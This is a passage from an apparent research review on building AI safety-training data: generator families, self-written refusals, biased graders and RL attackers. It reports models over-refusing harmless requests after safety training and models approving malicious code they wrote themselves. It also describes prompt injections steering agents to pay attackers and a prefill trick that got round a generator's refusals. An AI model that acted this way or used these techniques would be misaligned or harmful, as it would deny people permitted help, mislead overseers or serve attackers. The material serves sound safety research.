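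An abliterated generator made from the trained model's own base would closely resemble these teachers. The danger is greatest if it writes the answers that the trained model learns to imitate. The harmful requests it writes are probably less dangerous, because developers often train a chatbot to predict the answers but not the user's messages. König and colleagues' data also contained no refusals of harmful requests. Real safety data contains many, which might cancel out some or all of the effect.

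*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) gives some evidence on whether later safety training can undo a trait that a student model inherits from a teacher with a different base model. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when safety conflicted with a work goal, and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both could answer correctly. They then trained three smaller models on the answers and gave these models scenarios in which an assistant must choose between its task and someone's safety.

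IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. A smaller Qwen model showed a similar difference, but the effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model. The difference remained when another model rewrote the answers before training.

Tang and Yen then trained the students on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Before this training, the Granite student taught by the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 16.6 points less often than the one taught by the unmodified teacher. Afterwards, both Granite students avoided harm much more often, and the gap had shrunk to 7.0 points. The gap between the Qwen students barely changed, from 14.6 to 12.8 points. Safety training can therefore make a student safer without fully removing what it learned from its teacher.

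The students did not consistently become more willing to answer openly harmful requests. This is only slightly reassuring, because the two teachers hardly differed in this willingness, so the students had little to inherit. A test with a helpful-only teacher and a student from a different base model would be more informative.

Until someone runs that test, a developer can limit the risk by having the helpful-only model write only the harmful requests and having a safety-trained model write the answers to imitate. If a helpful-only model has to write those answers, the developer can use König and colleagues' control by training a second copy on the unmodified model's answers to the same harmless requests and comparing how often the two copies comply with harmful ones.

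## Does a generator from another family help?

A helpful-only generator made from the trained model's own base has the same pretraining gaps, so a developer might try a generator from another family. The effect probably depends on whether that generator writes prompts or answers. Unfamiliar prompts are useful because they may contain harms that the trained model handles badly, but a model that learns to imitate unfamiliar answers can also pick up the other model's style and refusal habits.

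In the earlier example, the generator left out 82 of the 100 kinds of harm that the trained model mishandled. Suppose a generator from another family left out only 55, because its misses were less correlated with the model's failures. If the developer used both generators, both would miss between 37 and 55 kinds, depending on how much their misses overlapped. The correlation is unlikely to fall to zero, since unrelated models also fail on many of the same things.

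### Two attackers and one target

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) compared attackers from two model families against the same target. Its method, TrajRed, uses prompt injections to test AI agents that have tools such as email and online banking. For example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to send money to the attacker's account.

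TrajRed starts from six standard templates for planted instructions, such as one that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. An attacker model rewrites a template to suit the task. The researchers then run the agent and measure how far it gets through the sequence of tool calls the attacker wants. If the sequence has four calls and the agent makes the first three in order, the attack scores 3/4. The attacker model trains on pairs of rewrites and learns to prefer the one that got the agent further.

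| Attacker | Target agent | Successful attacks | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-4B | 41.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | 29.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 38.2% |

The Qwen attacker did better against the Gemma agent than the Gemma attacker did, even though the Gemma attacker was the same model as its target. Zhu and Yang conclude that an attacker's skill at finding weaknesses matters more than whether it comes from the target's family. Their reading is reasonable, and the result shows that the model most closely related to the target isn't always the best attacker. But comparing only two attackers can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of family. The Qwen model may be better at attacking any agent, which could mask either a benefit or a disadvantage of being related to the target.

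The missing comparison is the Gemma attacker against the Qwen agent. Against the Gemma agent, the Qwen attacker led by 5.5 percentage points. If its lead were the same against the Qwen agent, the Gemma attacker would score 36.3%, and a difference in skill alone would explain both results. If the Gemma attacker scored only 25%, the lead would grow to 16.8 points, which would suggest that attackers do better against their own family. A score of 45% would put the Gemma attacker ahead, which would suggest that attackers do worse against their own family.

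The 5.5-point difference may also be partly due to chance. The held-out test had 141 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and the overall figure gives four settings equal weight, although the travel setting had only 14 combinations.

A success rate doesn't show whether the two attackers found different weaknesses, which matters most for safety data. The benchmark also supplied the attacker's goals, so neither model had to come up with harms to pursue.

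### Six prompt writers and one classifier

An older study, *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024), varied the model that wrote the prompts and then trained a classifier on the results. The researchers wanted a safety classifier small enough to run on a phone. They started with an existing labelled dataset and had a language model write 100,000 more harmful requests, guided by examples from it. A second model wrote a refusal to each request, and a third wrote a harmful answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labelled the results, and the researchers trained a DeBERTa model with 435 million weights on them.

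The main prompt writer, a small Gemma model, produced a request only 13.0% of the time when the researchers asked for one. To get around the refusals, they started Gemma's reply with a phrase announcing that it had an idea for a prompt and let it continue, which raised the success rate to 96.8%. Telling Gemma to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase of its own didn't work, and the success rate was 10.4%. The researchers detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, so some of the successes may have been softened requests.

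They then repeated the training with five other prompt writers. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, averaged over four benchmarks. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier can catch more harmful text without raising more false alarms.

| Prompt writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (existing data only) | 0.796 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 0.812 |
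| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 0.819 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.821 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 0.821 |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8B | 0.822 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.836 |

Every prompt writer improved the average, and the averages differed by at most 0.024 between writers. The smallest model did best. The two models with little or no tendency to refuse, the pretrained Llama 3.1 and the fine-tuned Llama 2, did no better than safety-trained models whose responses began with words the researchers supplied. Once a generator is producing requests, any remaining tendency to refuse may not matter much for this kind of training.

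The difference is larger on ToxicChat, the benchmark built from real users' conversations, than in the averages. Gemma's requests raised the ToxicChat score from 0.684 to 0.755, while those from the pretrained Llama lowered it to 0.659. A developer who picked a generator by its average score could miss a drop on the benchmark that most resembles real use.

None of these comparisons shows what happens when the prompt writer and the trained model are related. DeBERTa is an older type of model and shares no pretraining run with any of the six generators, so Lee and colleagues compared generators that were all more or less unrelated to the model they trained. All six also worked from the same examples and had the same grader, which would make their data more alike than six independent collections.

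### Pooling four families

A more recent study comes closer to a direct test because it mixes data from several families and checks the result on conversations in which people were trying to cause harm. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained *activation probes*, tiny classifiers that read another model's internal activity, to recognise whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an answer could harm someone, and whether an answer follows the user's instruction. Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote the training conversations.

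Pooling the four generators' data improved the probes for high-stakes situations, made no difference to the probes for harmful answers, and worsened the probes for instruction following. So a developer can't assume that adding model families will improve the data, even when the families come from different companies.

One likely reason for the null result on harm is that training on some kinds of generated conversation already helped the probe on others. Checkervarty removed one kind of conversation from the training data and tested the probe on that kind. For harmful answers, the probe typically kept 90% of its improvement with generated data and 76% with real conversations, so the missing data had a fairly small effect. But the kinds were broad, such as everyday dilemmas and openly harmful requests. If no generator had written about a rare fraud, the data might contain nothing similar enough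 to help the probe detect it.

The results on human attacks are less encouraging. This test mixed harmless conversations with some of the most harmful ones that paid red teamers had drawn out of an early Anthropic model. Scores here run from 0.5 (chance) to 1. Probes trained on generated data levelled off between 0.71 and 0.79 with all four generators, even though the instructions described this kind of conversation. When a language model instead wrote the instructions after reading real examples, the probes levelled off between 0.87 and 0.92. Probes trained on real conversations from the same source scored almost 1.

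Data from four families therefore fell short of the human data by similar amounts, and improving the instructions helped far more than changing the generator. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the harmful and harmless conversations in this test covered different topics. A probe trained on real examples could have scored well partly by recognising those topics.

Checkervarty also found that the choice of generator explained almost none of the variation in the performance probes eventually reached, across four models whose activity the probes read. This doesn't rule out a family effect, which would appear only in particular pairings of generator and model. For example, probes reading Llama 3.2 1B, one of the four models, might do unusually poorly when the Llama generator wrote the data. The analysis combines the effects of all such pairings with random noise in an unexplained remainder,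 which made up 59% of the variation. Checkervarty has released the generated sets, so the data needed to look for a family effect may already exist.

### The same instructions, the same gaps

The probes for instruction following show how much generators from different families depend on their prompts. None of the four generators produced data that worked well when given a general prompt containing only a definition and one example. Checkervarty then added a paragraph listing six ways an answer can fail to follow an instruction, such as repeating an answer to an earlier question.

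| Generator | Score with general prompt | Score with list of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.712 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.789 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.665 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.710 |

Three of the four generators improved by 0.14 or more on instruction following once somebody had named the failures, so they could write the examples but hadn't done so without being asked. Instruction following isn't a kind of harm, and the longer prompt added at most 0.03 for harmful answers, so the effect varies a lot by subject. Still, the instruction-following result is a measured case of the problem with shared specifications, which switching to another company's generator doesn't solve.

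*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence about variety. The researchers used several versions of a safety classifier, instead of one, to pick out difficult training examples. The versions shared a base model but were trained on different data. The average F1 score rose by about half a point out of 100 at each of three model sizes, for instance from 83.59 to 84.04 for the largest. Even this small gain may come from having more examples, because the researchers added the new ones to the original set.

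*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on synthetic data from one model with models fine-tuned on synthetic data from several. Models trained on data from a single small model seemed most likely to give dangerous answers under attack. The small size of the source model could explain some of that risk, so the result is only weak evidence for using several sources.

The argument for changing families is stronger than the evidence on prompts. An unrelated generator can work at least as well as a related one, and a developer loses little by trying it. But none of these results shows that an unrelated generator finds harms that the trained model's own family would have missed.

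### A model's own answers change it least

There is a mathematical reason to prefer answers written by the model being trained. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) proposed having a reasoning model write its own safety training answers, and compared this with methods that use an outside teacher.

Their argument uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let p be the probabilities that the model currently gives to each possible answer to a prompt. A filter accepts some answers as safe, and α is the probability that the model's own answer passes. Let p⁺ be the model's own probabilities after removing the rejected answers and scaling up the rest so that they add to 1. If r is any other set of probabilities over the accepted answers, then

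KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The left side measures how far the training answers are from the model's current behavior. The first term on the right is the minimum distance required to give only safe answers, and it is the same whoever writes them. The second term is zero when the training answers have exactly the same probabilities as the model's own answers after filtering, and positive otherwise. So of all possible sets of safe answers, the model's own change it least.

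Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 60% of the time, refuses briefly 30% of the time, and refuses with an explanation 10% of the time. The filter removes the harmful answers, so α is 0.4, and the remaining answers are 75% brief refusals and 25% explanations. That mixture has a divergence of 0.92 from the model's original distribution. A teacher that gives 20% brief refusals and 80% explanations is just as safe, but its answers have a divergence of 1.58. The extra 0.67 (the figures are rounded) comes entirely from the teacher's different mix of refusals.

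A developer may want a larger change in the model if the teacher's explanations are better than the model's own. The result is about preserving what the model already does, such as reasoning, and divergence doesn't measure whether the model has become safer.

### Getting safe answers from an unsafe model

Self-generated safety data also poses a practical difficulty, because a model that needs safety training gives few safe answers to the requests that matter most. One existing procedure samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. If the model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, the procedure keeps the prompt with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the model answers safely 40% of the time, the probability is only 1%, so the procedure tends to discard the prompts the model most needs to learn from.

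ThinkSafe avoids most of this loss by adding an instruction that tells the model the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. Llama Guard 3 removes any answer that is still unsafe, and the model trains on the rest without seeing the instruction. For harmless prompts, the copy answers normally.

The instruction changes how the model refuses, so its answers no longer have exactly the probabilities p⁺. Lee and colleagues worked out when they are still closer than a teacher's. If λ is the share of harmful prompts, the model's own answers win when

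(1 − λ)G_b + λG_h > λH

Here G_b and G_h are the teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and H is the extra divergence the instruction causes. When most prompts are harmless, H has little weight and the condition is easy to meet, but not guaranteed. A teacher whose refusals closely resembled the model's own could do better.

The researchers tested the method on four sizes of Qwen3. The table compares the original models with models trained on their own answers and models trained on answers from SafeChain, a dataset written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. "Safety errors" is the average of the harmful answer rates on three benchmarks and the rate of wrongly refused requests on a fourth, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average on four maths and science tests.

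| Qwen3 size | Safety errors: original | Own answers | DeepSeek-R1's answers | Reasoning: original | Own answers | DeepSeek-R1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.2% | 29.7% | 45.3% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 39.9% |
| 1.7B | 35.3% | 17.4% | 37.6% | 64.9% | 64.4% | 60.9% |
| 4B | 22.6% | 5.1% | 31.6% | 74.5% | 77.2% | 73.9% |
| 8B | 19.6% | 4.5% | 29.4% | 76.1% | 78.4% | 78.7% |

Training on their own answers made the models much safer at every size and had little effect on their reasoning, or improved it. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers made the three larger models less safe. Both methods used the same prompts, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote its answers without an instruction to refuse, so the source of the answers isn't the only difference. The instruction was clearly important. When the 8B model trained on answers it had written without the instruction, using the five-sample procedure,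 its safety errors rose slightly, to 21.3%.

### Swapping teachers

In a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, write refusals under the same instruction, then trained each model on the other's answers.

The DeepSeek model's safety errors fell by 14.3 percentage points when it trained on Qwen's answers, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. But the DeepSeek model's reasoning got worse with Qwen's answers, while training on its own answers improved it by 3.5 points. Qwen's reasoning fell much further, by 22.6 points, after training on the DeepSeek model's answers, compared with about half a point after training on its own.

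Training on outside answers can therefore make a model safer than training on its own, but it can also weaken the model's reasoning. Both effects appeared in a larger DeepSeek model. Training on STAR-1, a dataset written by a bigger outside teacher, reduced its safety errors to 13.6%, compared with 19.1% when it trained on its own answers, but left its reasoning score about three points lower.

The two models in the swap are related, since DeepSeek built its 1.5B model on a Qwen2.5 base. Swapping generators can therefore cause a large loss of reasoning even between related models. The loss seems to depend on how differently the models write. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B could predict its own ThinkSafe answers very well, with a *perplexity* of 1.55, where 1 would mean predicting every word with certainty. Its perplexity on the STAR-1 answers was 7.35.

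In ThinkSafe, the trained model wrote only the answers. The prompts that had already been labeled as harmful came from the existing SafeChain dataset, and the filter came from another model family. ThinkSafe therefore doesn't show that a model can write all of its own safety data.

### Teachers that make models refuse too much

Training on an outside teacher's answers can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that accept images and text. In one example, the model is given a picture of a basketball game and has to judge whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. A model trained on an outside teacher's answers wrote that the sentence probably referred to basketball, but refused anyway because the word could also be violent.

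The researchers took the prompts from an existing safety dataset and replaced the teacher's answers with ones written by the model being trained.

| Model and source of answers | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, before training | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, outside teacher | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| LLaVA-CoT, own answers | 1.7% | 55.9% |
| R1-OneVision, before training | 60.3% | 33.4% |
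| R1-OneVision, outside teacher | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| R1-OneVision, own answers | 2.6% | 58.7% |

Using the models' own answers reduced unnecessary refusals by 11 to 16 points and left safety about the same, slightly better for one model and slightly worse for the other. The tests used harmless requests that look sensitive, so the refusal rates would be much lower in ordinary use. Both models still refused such requests far more often than before training. Safety training caused most of the increase, and the choice of teacher added to it.

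The models needed a lot of help to write these answers. Training LLaVA-CoT on answers it wrote without guidance left the attack success rate at 51.4%. Adding a general safety instruction like ThinkSafe's lowered it only to 40.5%, partly because such instructions work poorly when the harmful request is inside an image. In a separate test without training, the instruction cut harmful answers to written requests from 55.6% to zero, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same requests appeared as pictures of text. Yousaf and colleagues had to guide the model's reasoning in one step and its final answer in another to lower the attack success rate to 1.7%.

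López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found a similar effect when they changed the answers to harmless prompts, which developers mix into training data to stop a model from refusing everything. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary questions about politics. When they replaced outside answers to the harmless prompts with the model's own, it wrongly refused 13 of 250 safe requests (5.2%), down from 38 (15.2%). The two training sets weren't perfectly matched, and training on its own answers made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests.

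Training a model on its own answers doesn't prevent it from refusing safe requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on refusals it had written, its rate of unsafe answers on general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but it refused 74% of the safe requests. The balance between harmful and harmless examples had a bigger effect than who wrote them.

Their experiments also show that relying on a model's own answers can leave gaps in the data. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 harmful prompts, almost 20% of the total. Dropping those prompts would lose some of the hardest cases, even if an outside generator had supplied them. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79. A developer who combines outside prompts with the model's own answers should therefore check which prompts never get an acceptable one.

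### Outside prompts, own answers

Together, these results suggest having other sources, including generators from other families, write the harmful prompts, and having the trained model write the answers, given an instruction that identifies the harm.

For the new payment app, a generator with more recent pretraining could write a request for help with the refund scam. The trained model might not recognise the scam, but it could probably refuse once told that the request was harmful. Training would then teach it to refuse without being told. Using an unaltered copy of the trained model as the teacher also avoids the risk that an abliterated teacher would pass on its willingness to comply.

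The model's own answers are a poor choice when it lacks the training or knowledge to answer well. Lee and colleagues assume that the model can already recognise harm because of earlier safety training, which may not be true of a base model. They also tested only single requests, most of which called for a plain refusal. Someone who has taken too many pills needs accurate advice, and telling a model that the situation is dangerous won't give it medical knowledge it lacks. For such cases, a developer may have to use answers from a better-informed model or a person, even if some of the model's own style is lost.

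Combining another family's prompts with a model's own answers is still a proposal. In the studies of prompts, researchers either trained classifiers unrelated to the generators or measured attacks without training on them. In the studies of answers, they used existing prompts. To test the combination, researchers could have two model families each write prompts and answers, then train a model from each family on all four pairings of prompts and answers. Training models from both families would separate the benefit of an unrelated generator from the benefit of a more skilful one. If the proposal is right, each model should do best with the other family's prompts and its own answers. People would have to supply the test harms, including some not covered by the principles given to the generators.

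## What if the same family also labels and filters the data?

Prompts from an unfamiliar source are of little use if a grader mislabels them. For example, a developer might ask a generator from another model family for requests involving the abuse of older people. The generator might write a message from someone whose mother gets confused in the evenings, asking how to word a bank form so that she signs it before she starts asking questions. A grader from the trained model's family might mistake this for a tired carer's question about paperwork and label it harmless.

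If the developer keeps only the requests labelled harmful, the trained model never sees the message. If the developer also keeps harmless requests, the model learns to answer the message helpfully. In reinforcement learning, the grader may give a high score to an answer that suggests reassuring wording for the form. These last two cases are worse than a gap in the data because they train the model to help.

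More samples can make up for a generator that rarely produces examples of a harm, but they don't correct a grader that fails to recognise it. If the generator writes a message like this once in 100,000 attempts, a million attempts produce about ten. A grader that mislabels 90% of them gets about one right and nine wrong. With ten million attempts, it would get about ten right and 90 wrong. Taking a vote across several runs of the same grader won't help either if it makes the same mistake each time.

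A related grader could cancel the benefit of an unrelated generator. In the earlier example, a generator from another family covered 45 of the 100 kinds of harm that the trained model mishandled, while a closely related one covered 18. If the grader recognised a third of the 45 kinds, only 15 would reach the trained model with the right label.

### Judges that favour their relatives

In most research on related graders, models judge the general quality of answers, not their safety. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller base model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge the resulting models against each other.

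Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 40% of those judged by Gemini, its average win rate is 50%. Its 60% win rate under its own teacher is a fifth higher than that average, so the score is 20%. The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the generator, using students built on Mistral-7B.

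| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same developer and series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as large when the model that wrote the training data had learned from the judge's answers as when it was the judge itself. In those two rows, a Mistral model wrote the data for a new student, so the judge's influence survived an extra round of training. Having the same developer had little effect by itself.

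Even using the same model as generator and judge didn't always cause leakage. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the score was close to zero. The training method also mattered. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the large models, instead of writing answers to imitate, chose between pairs of answers, which is closer to a grader's job.

Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. A grader that prefers familiar prose could rank a harmful answer above a safe one even if it can recognise the harm. Li and colleagues also found more leakage on subjective questions than on maths, and judgments about harm are often subjective.

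A judge that often picks its own family's answers may be picking the better ones. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, controlled for this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge rated its own text. On average, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges, ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Judges tended to favour text they could easily predict, which statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect. But the judges' inconsistency was a bigger problem than the family effect, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

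Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them on the CAPA measure. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. The judges apparently accepted more mistakes when those mistakes resembled their own.

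Some of the earlier evidence that models favour their own answers may be an artefact. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and compared each judge's choices with those it made when neither answer was its own. The judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This weakens the case for self-preference, but a grader that is unsure about hard cases in safety data can still mislabel them, whoever wrote them.

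*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. But when a judge's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, the more accurate judges were more likely to prefer their own. A stronger grader may therefore make fewer mistakes overall but be worse at noticing those it shares with the generator.

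### Mistakes in a model's own text

In some pipelines, a model reviews its own answer in the same conversation, as in the critique stage of *Constitutional AI*. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how this affects error correction by placing identical mistakes either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. One such mistake was the claim that one plus one is three.

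If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of the same errors in its own replies, its *self-correction blind spot* is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't do so on their own. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data that rarely shows an assistant correcting itself. Training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76.0%.

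Those errors were planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They probably missed some of the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge, which they would still lack in a new conversation. These were errors of maths and fact, so the rates may not carry over to harm, but they suggest that a copy of the generator would be a poor check on its genuine mistakes.

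In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote code or used tools such as email, then rated how risky or correct their own actions were, either in the same conversation or in a new one. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious planted instruction when it had just written that code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 in the original one.

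Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The lenient ratings came mainly from the layout of the conversation, so a developer can avoid most of this effect by copying the text into a new conversation before grading it. Extra reasoning didn't consistently help. Testing the grader on another model's work can miss the problem. In one test, the grader's ratings separated working from broken code almost perfectly when another model had written the code, but less well when the grader had written it.

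### Do graders go easy on their relatives' harmful answers?

The few tests of family bias in safety labels have found little, but they are weak. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, had several leading models grade answers and found no strong pattern of leniency towards their own families. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's labels on mental health conversations with those of a Gemini model. The two agreed on 60.3% of replies from GPT-3.5 counsellors and 61.9% of those from Gemini counsellors, which the paper takes as evidence against family bias.

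Agreement rates are a doubtful way to detect leniency. If each grader excused its own relatives, the two would disagree more about both groups, and the rates could still be similar. Agreement was no better than chance for five of the eight counsellor models, which is more worrying. Both studies also looked for graders that favour a relative's answers. These comparisons wouldn't reveal a grader that treated every family equally but overlooked the same harm in all of them.

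*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) compared labels from a set of rules with labels from a model acting as judge, on 443 pairs of answers. The judge reversed 93 of the rule-based labels (21%), even though the same model had supplied the information that the rules used. Models trained on the judge's labels refused harmless requests about 5 percentage points more often than models trained on the rule-based labels, with no detectable difference in how often they refused toxic ones.

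Different labels changed the model's behaviour, but not its safety on this test. The experiment doesn't show which labels were right. The paper also warns that the rules and the judge may have agreed on the other 350 pairs partly because both relied on the same model.

### Is a harm easier to recognise than to invent?

A generator has to produce the bank-form message from everything a person might write, while a grader only has to read it and answer yes or no. The text may also contain clues, so a grader that has no information about a new payment app might still detect that a message about refunds involves deceiving someone. If recognizing such messages is much easier than generating them, a related grader could be safe to use even where a related generator isn't.

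Nobody seems to have directly compared the harms a model writes unprompted with those it recognises. The limited evidence suggests that models recognise some harms more easily than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The bank form looks more like unsafe advice than explicit harm.

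A developer can't settle the question by testing a grader on text that the grader wrote. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on conversations written by GPT-5.5, then repeated the ranking with Claude Opus 4.7 as the writer. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The test wasn't about safety and the second round had only 131 pairs of conversations, but a model evidently ranks higher as a judge when it wrote the conversations being judged.

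Recognising a harm also isn't enough to make an example safe to train on. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Giving the grader a written policy

A written policy may not help a grader notice harms it would otherwise miss. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges with and without a policy, using prompts that people had labelled. The judges were about as accurate either way, which suggests that they were relying on ideas of safety from their own training.

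The researchers then changed the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any sexual content as unsafe. Another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On the multilingual prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels but changed only about 5%. Most of the judges could follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could apply unfamiliar rules but had trouble when the rules conflicted with what they had learned about safety.

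This is a problem for a developer who adds a rule because the grader doesn't treat something as harmful. When the judges sorted prompts into categories 1 and 2 instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions, they followed the changed policies more than twice as well, though still imperfectly.

Giving judges missing information was easier than giving them a new standard. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts that depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, although it didn't help every judge. A short description of the payment app might therefore help a grader label the refund scam, but somebody has to know that the grader needs it.

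### Human checks and graders from other families

Researchers often have people check a sample of a model's labels. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) labelled answers by a majority vote of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and the vote matched human labels about 94% of the time on 200 answers per language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 answers as unsafe, and GPT-4o marked 150. People and models can reach similar totals while disagreeing about individual answers, but these results are good evidence that model graders handle common cases reasonably well.

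Random checks are much less useful for rare harms. If one label in 10,000 is a mistake like the one about the bank form, a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including one.

A grader from another family is also inexpensive, and some pipelines already use one. ThinkSafe, for example, filtered Qwen's answers with Llama Guard. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, never uses a judge to score models from its own family. This prevents a judge from favouring those models, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes, which Kim and colleagues found among accurate models even when they came from different developers.

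With several graders, the voting rule also matters. If three graders each miss a harm 30% of the time, independently, then together they miss it 66% of the time when all three must flag it, 22% when a majority must, and 3% when one flag is enough. Shared mistakes would bring these figures closer together, and accepting a single flag also raises the most false alarms. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a unanimous rule, in which a word counted as unsafe only if Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all agreed. A classifier trained on those labels was worse at identifying unsafe words than one trained with the paper's own method, though the paper didn't test other voting rules.

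None of these studies measured whether human checks or an outside grader reduced the harms that a model still mishandled after training. People's time is probably better spent on disagreements than on random samples. If two graders disagree about 2% of 100,000 prompts, people have 2,000 to read. The pipeline also produces another kind of disagreement with no extra work, when the developer asks the generator for a harmful request and the grader labels the result harmless. Either the generator softened the request or the grader missed the harm, and a person can usually tell which by reading it. The bank-form message would be among these cases unless the pipeline had already deleted it.

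## Can search against the trained model find what the generator would not think of?

Most of the generators described so far write harmful requests without testing them on the trained model. A developer can instead try each request on that model and reward the generator whenever the model fails. This trains the generator as an attacker that searches for that model's weak points, so what it would write without the reward matters less.

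### What a reward does to a rare prompt

Suppose an attacker writes a certain kind of prompt once in 100,000 attempts, and only that kind makes the trained model misbehave. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward the attacker for success but penalise it for drifting too far from the model it started as. The best it can do under those rules is to write each prompt x with probability

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

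where r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add to 1. If a success earns 1, a failure earns 0, and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of a successful prompt by about 22,000. The rare kind then makes up about 18% of what the attacker writes.

The same formula shows where search can fail. A prompt that starts with probability zero stays at zero, so an attacker with no information about the new payment app still won't write the refund scam. Common successes also crowd out rare ones. Suppose a well-known trick that makes up 1% of the attacker's prompts also works. The weights of the trick and the rare kind grow by the same factor, so the trick gets more than 99% of the attempts and the rare kind gets about 0.1%. Something like this probably happened to Perez and colleagues' attacker, which eventually used the word "invisible"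 in 78% of its questions.

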